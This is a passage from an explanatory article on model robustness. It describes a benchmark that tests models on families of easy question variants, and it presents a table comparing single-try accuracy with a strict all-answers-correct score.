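Robustness was less of a problem in sentiment classification. With standard distillation, the DeBERTa student scored 92.7% on the film review sentences in SST-2, 91.4% on Yelp reviews and 87.3% on product reviews.

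### One correct answer or sixteen?

An average score can also hide how often a model fails when someone repeats or slightly changes a question. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures this with 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The questions form 136 families, each with one original and three close variants. Each model answered every question six times.

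Their strictest score is the chance that a model gets all 16 answers right when four of its six answers to each question in a family are drawn at random. If a question has c correct answers out of six, the chance that all four drawn answers are correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The score for a family is the product of this value over its four questions. With one wrong answer among the 24, three questions have a value of 1 and the fourth has a value of 5/15, so the family scores 33% although 96% of the answers are correct.

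| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries and averaged 86% on the strict score. Some drop is inevitable. If errors were independent, a model that was right 97% of the time would get all 16 tries right in 61% of families. The actual scores are higher because the errors are concentrated on a few questions.

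Failures often depended on the details of one variant. In one family of four spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. Of the 108 answers to that variant, 78 were wrong, compared with 11 wrong answers to the other three questions combined. A test with only one of those three questions would not have revealed the problem.

The benchmark includes only questions that at least one trial model failed, so its scores do not estimate reliability on ordinary easy questions. Of these questions, 432 remain private to limit contamination. Individual human raters working without tools answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly.

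Most of the mistakes do not look like shortcuts. Kelly and colleagues used a language model to classify the wrong answers. It labelled 73% as errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects, and 8% as cases where the tested model solved a familiar version of the puzzle and missed the changed detail, or accepted a false premise. Solving the familiar version resembles a shortcut, because the usual answer is right for most versions of the puzzle on the web but wrong for the altered one.
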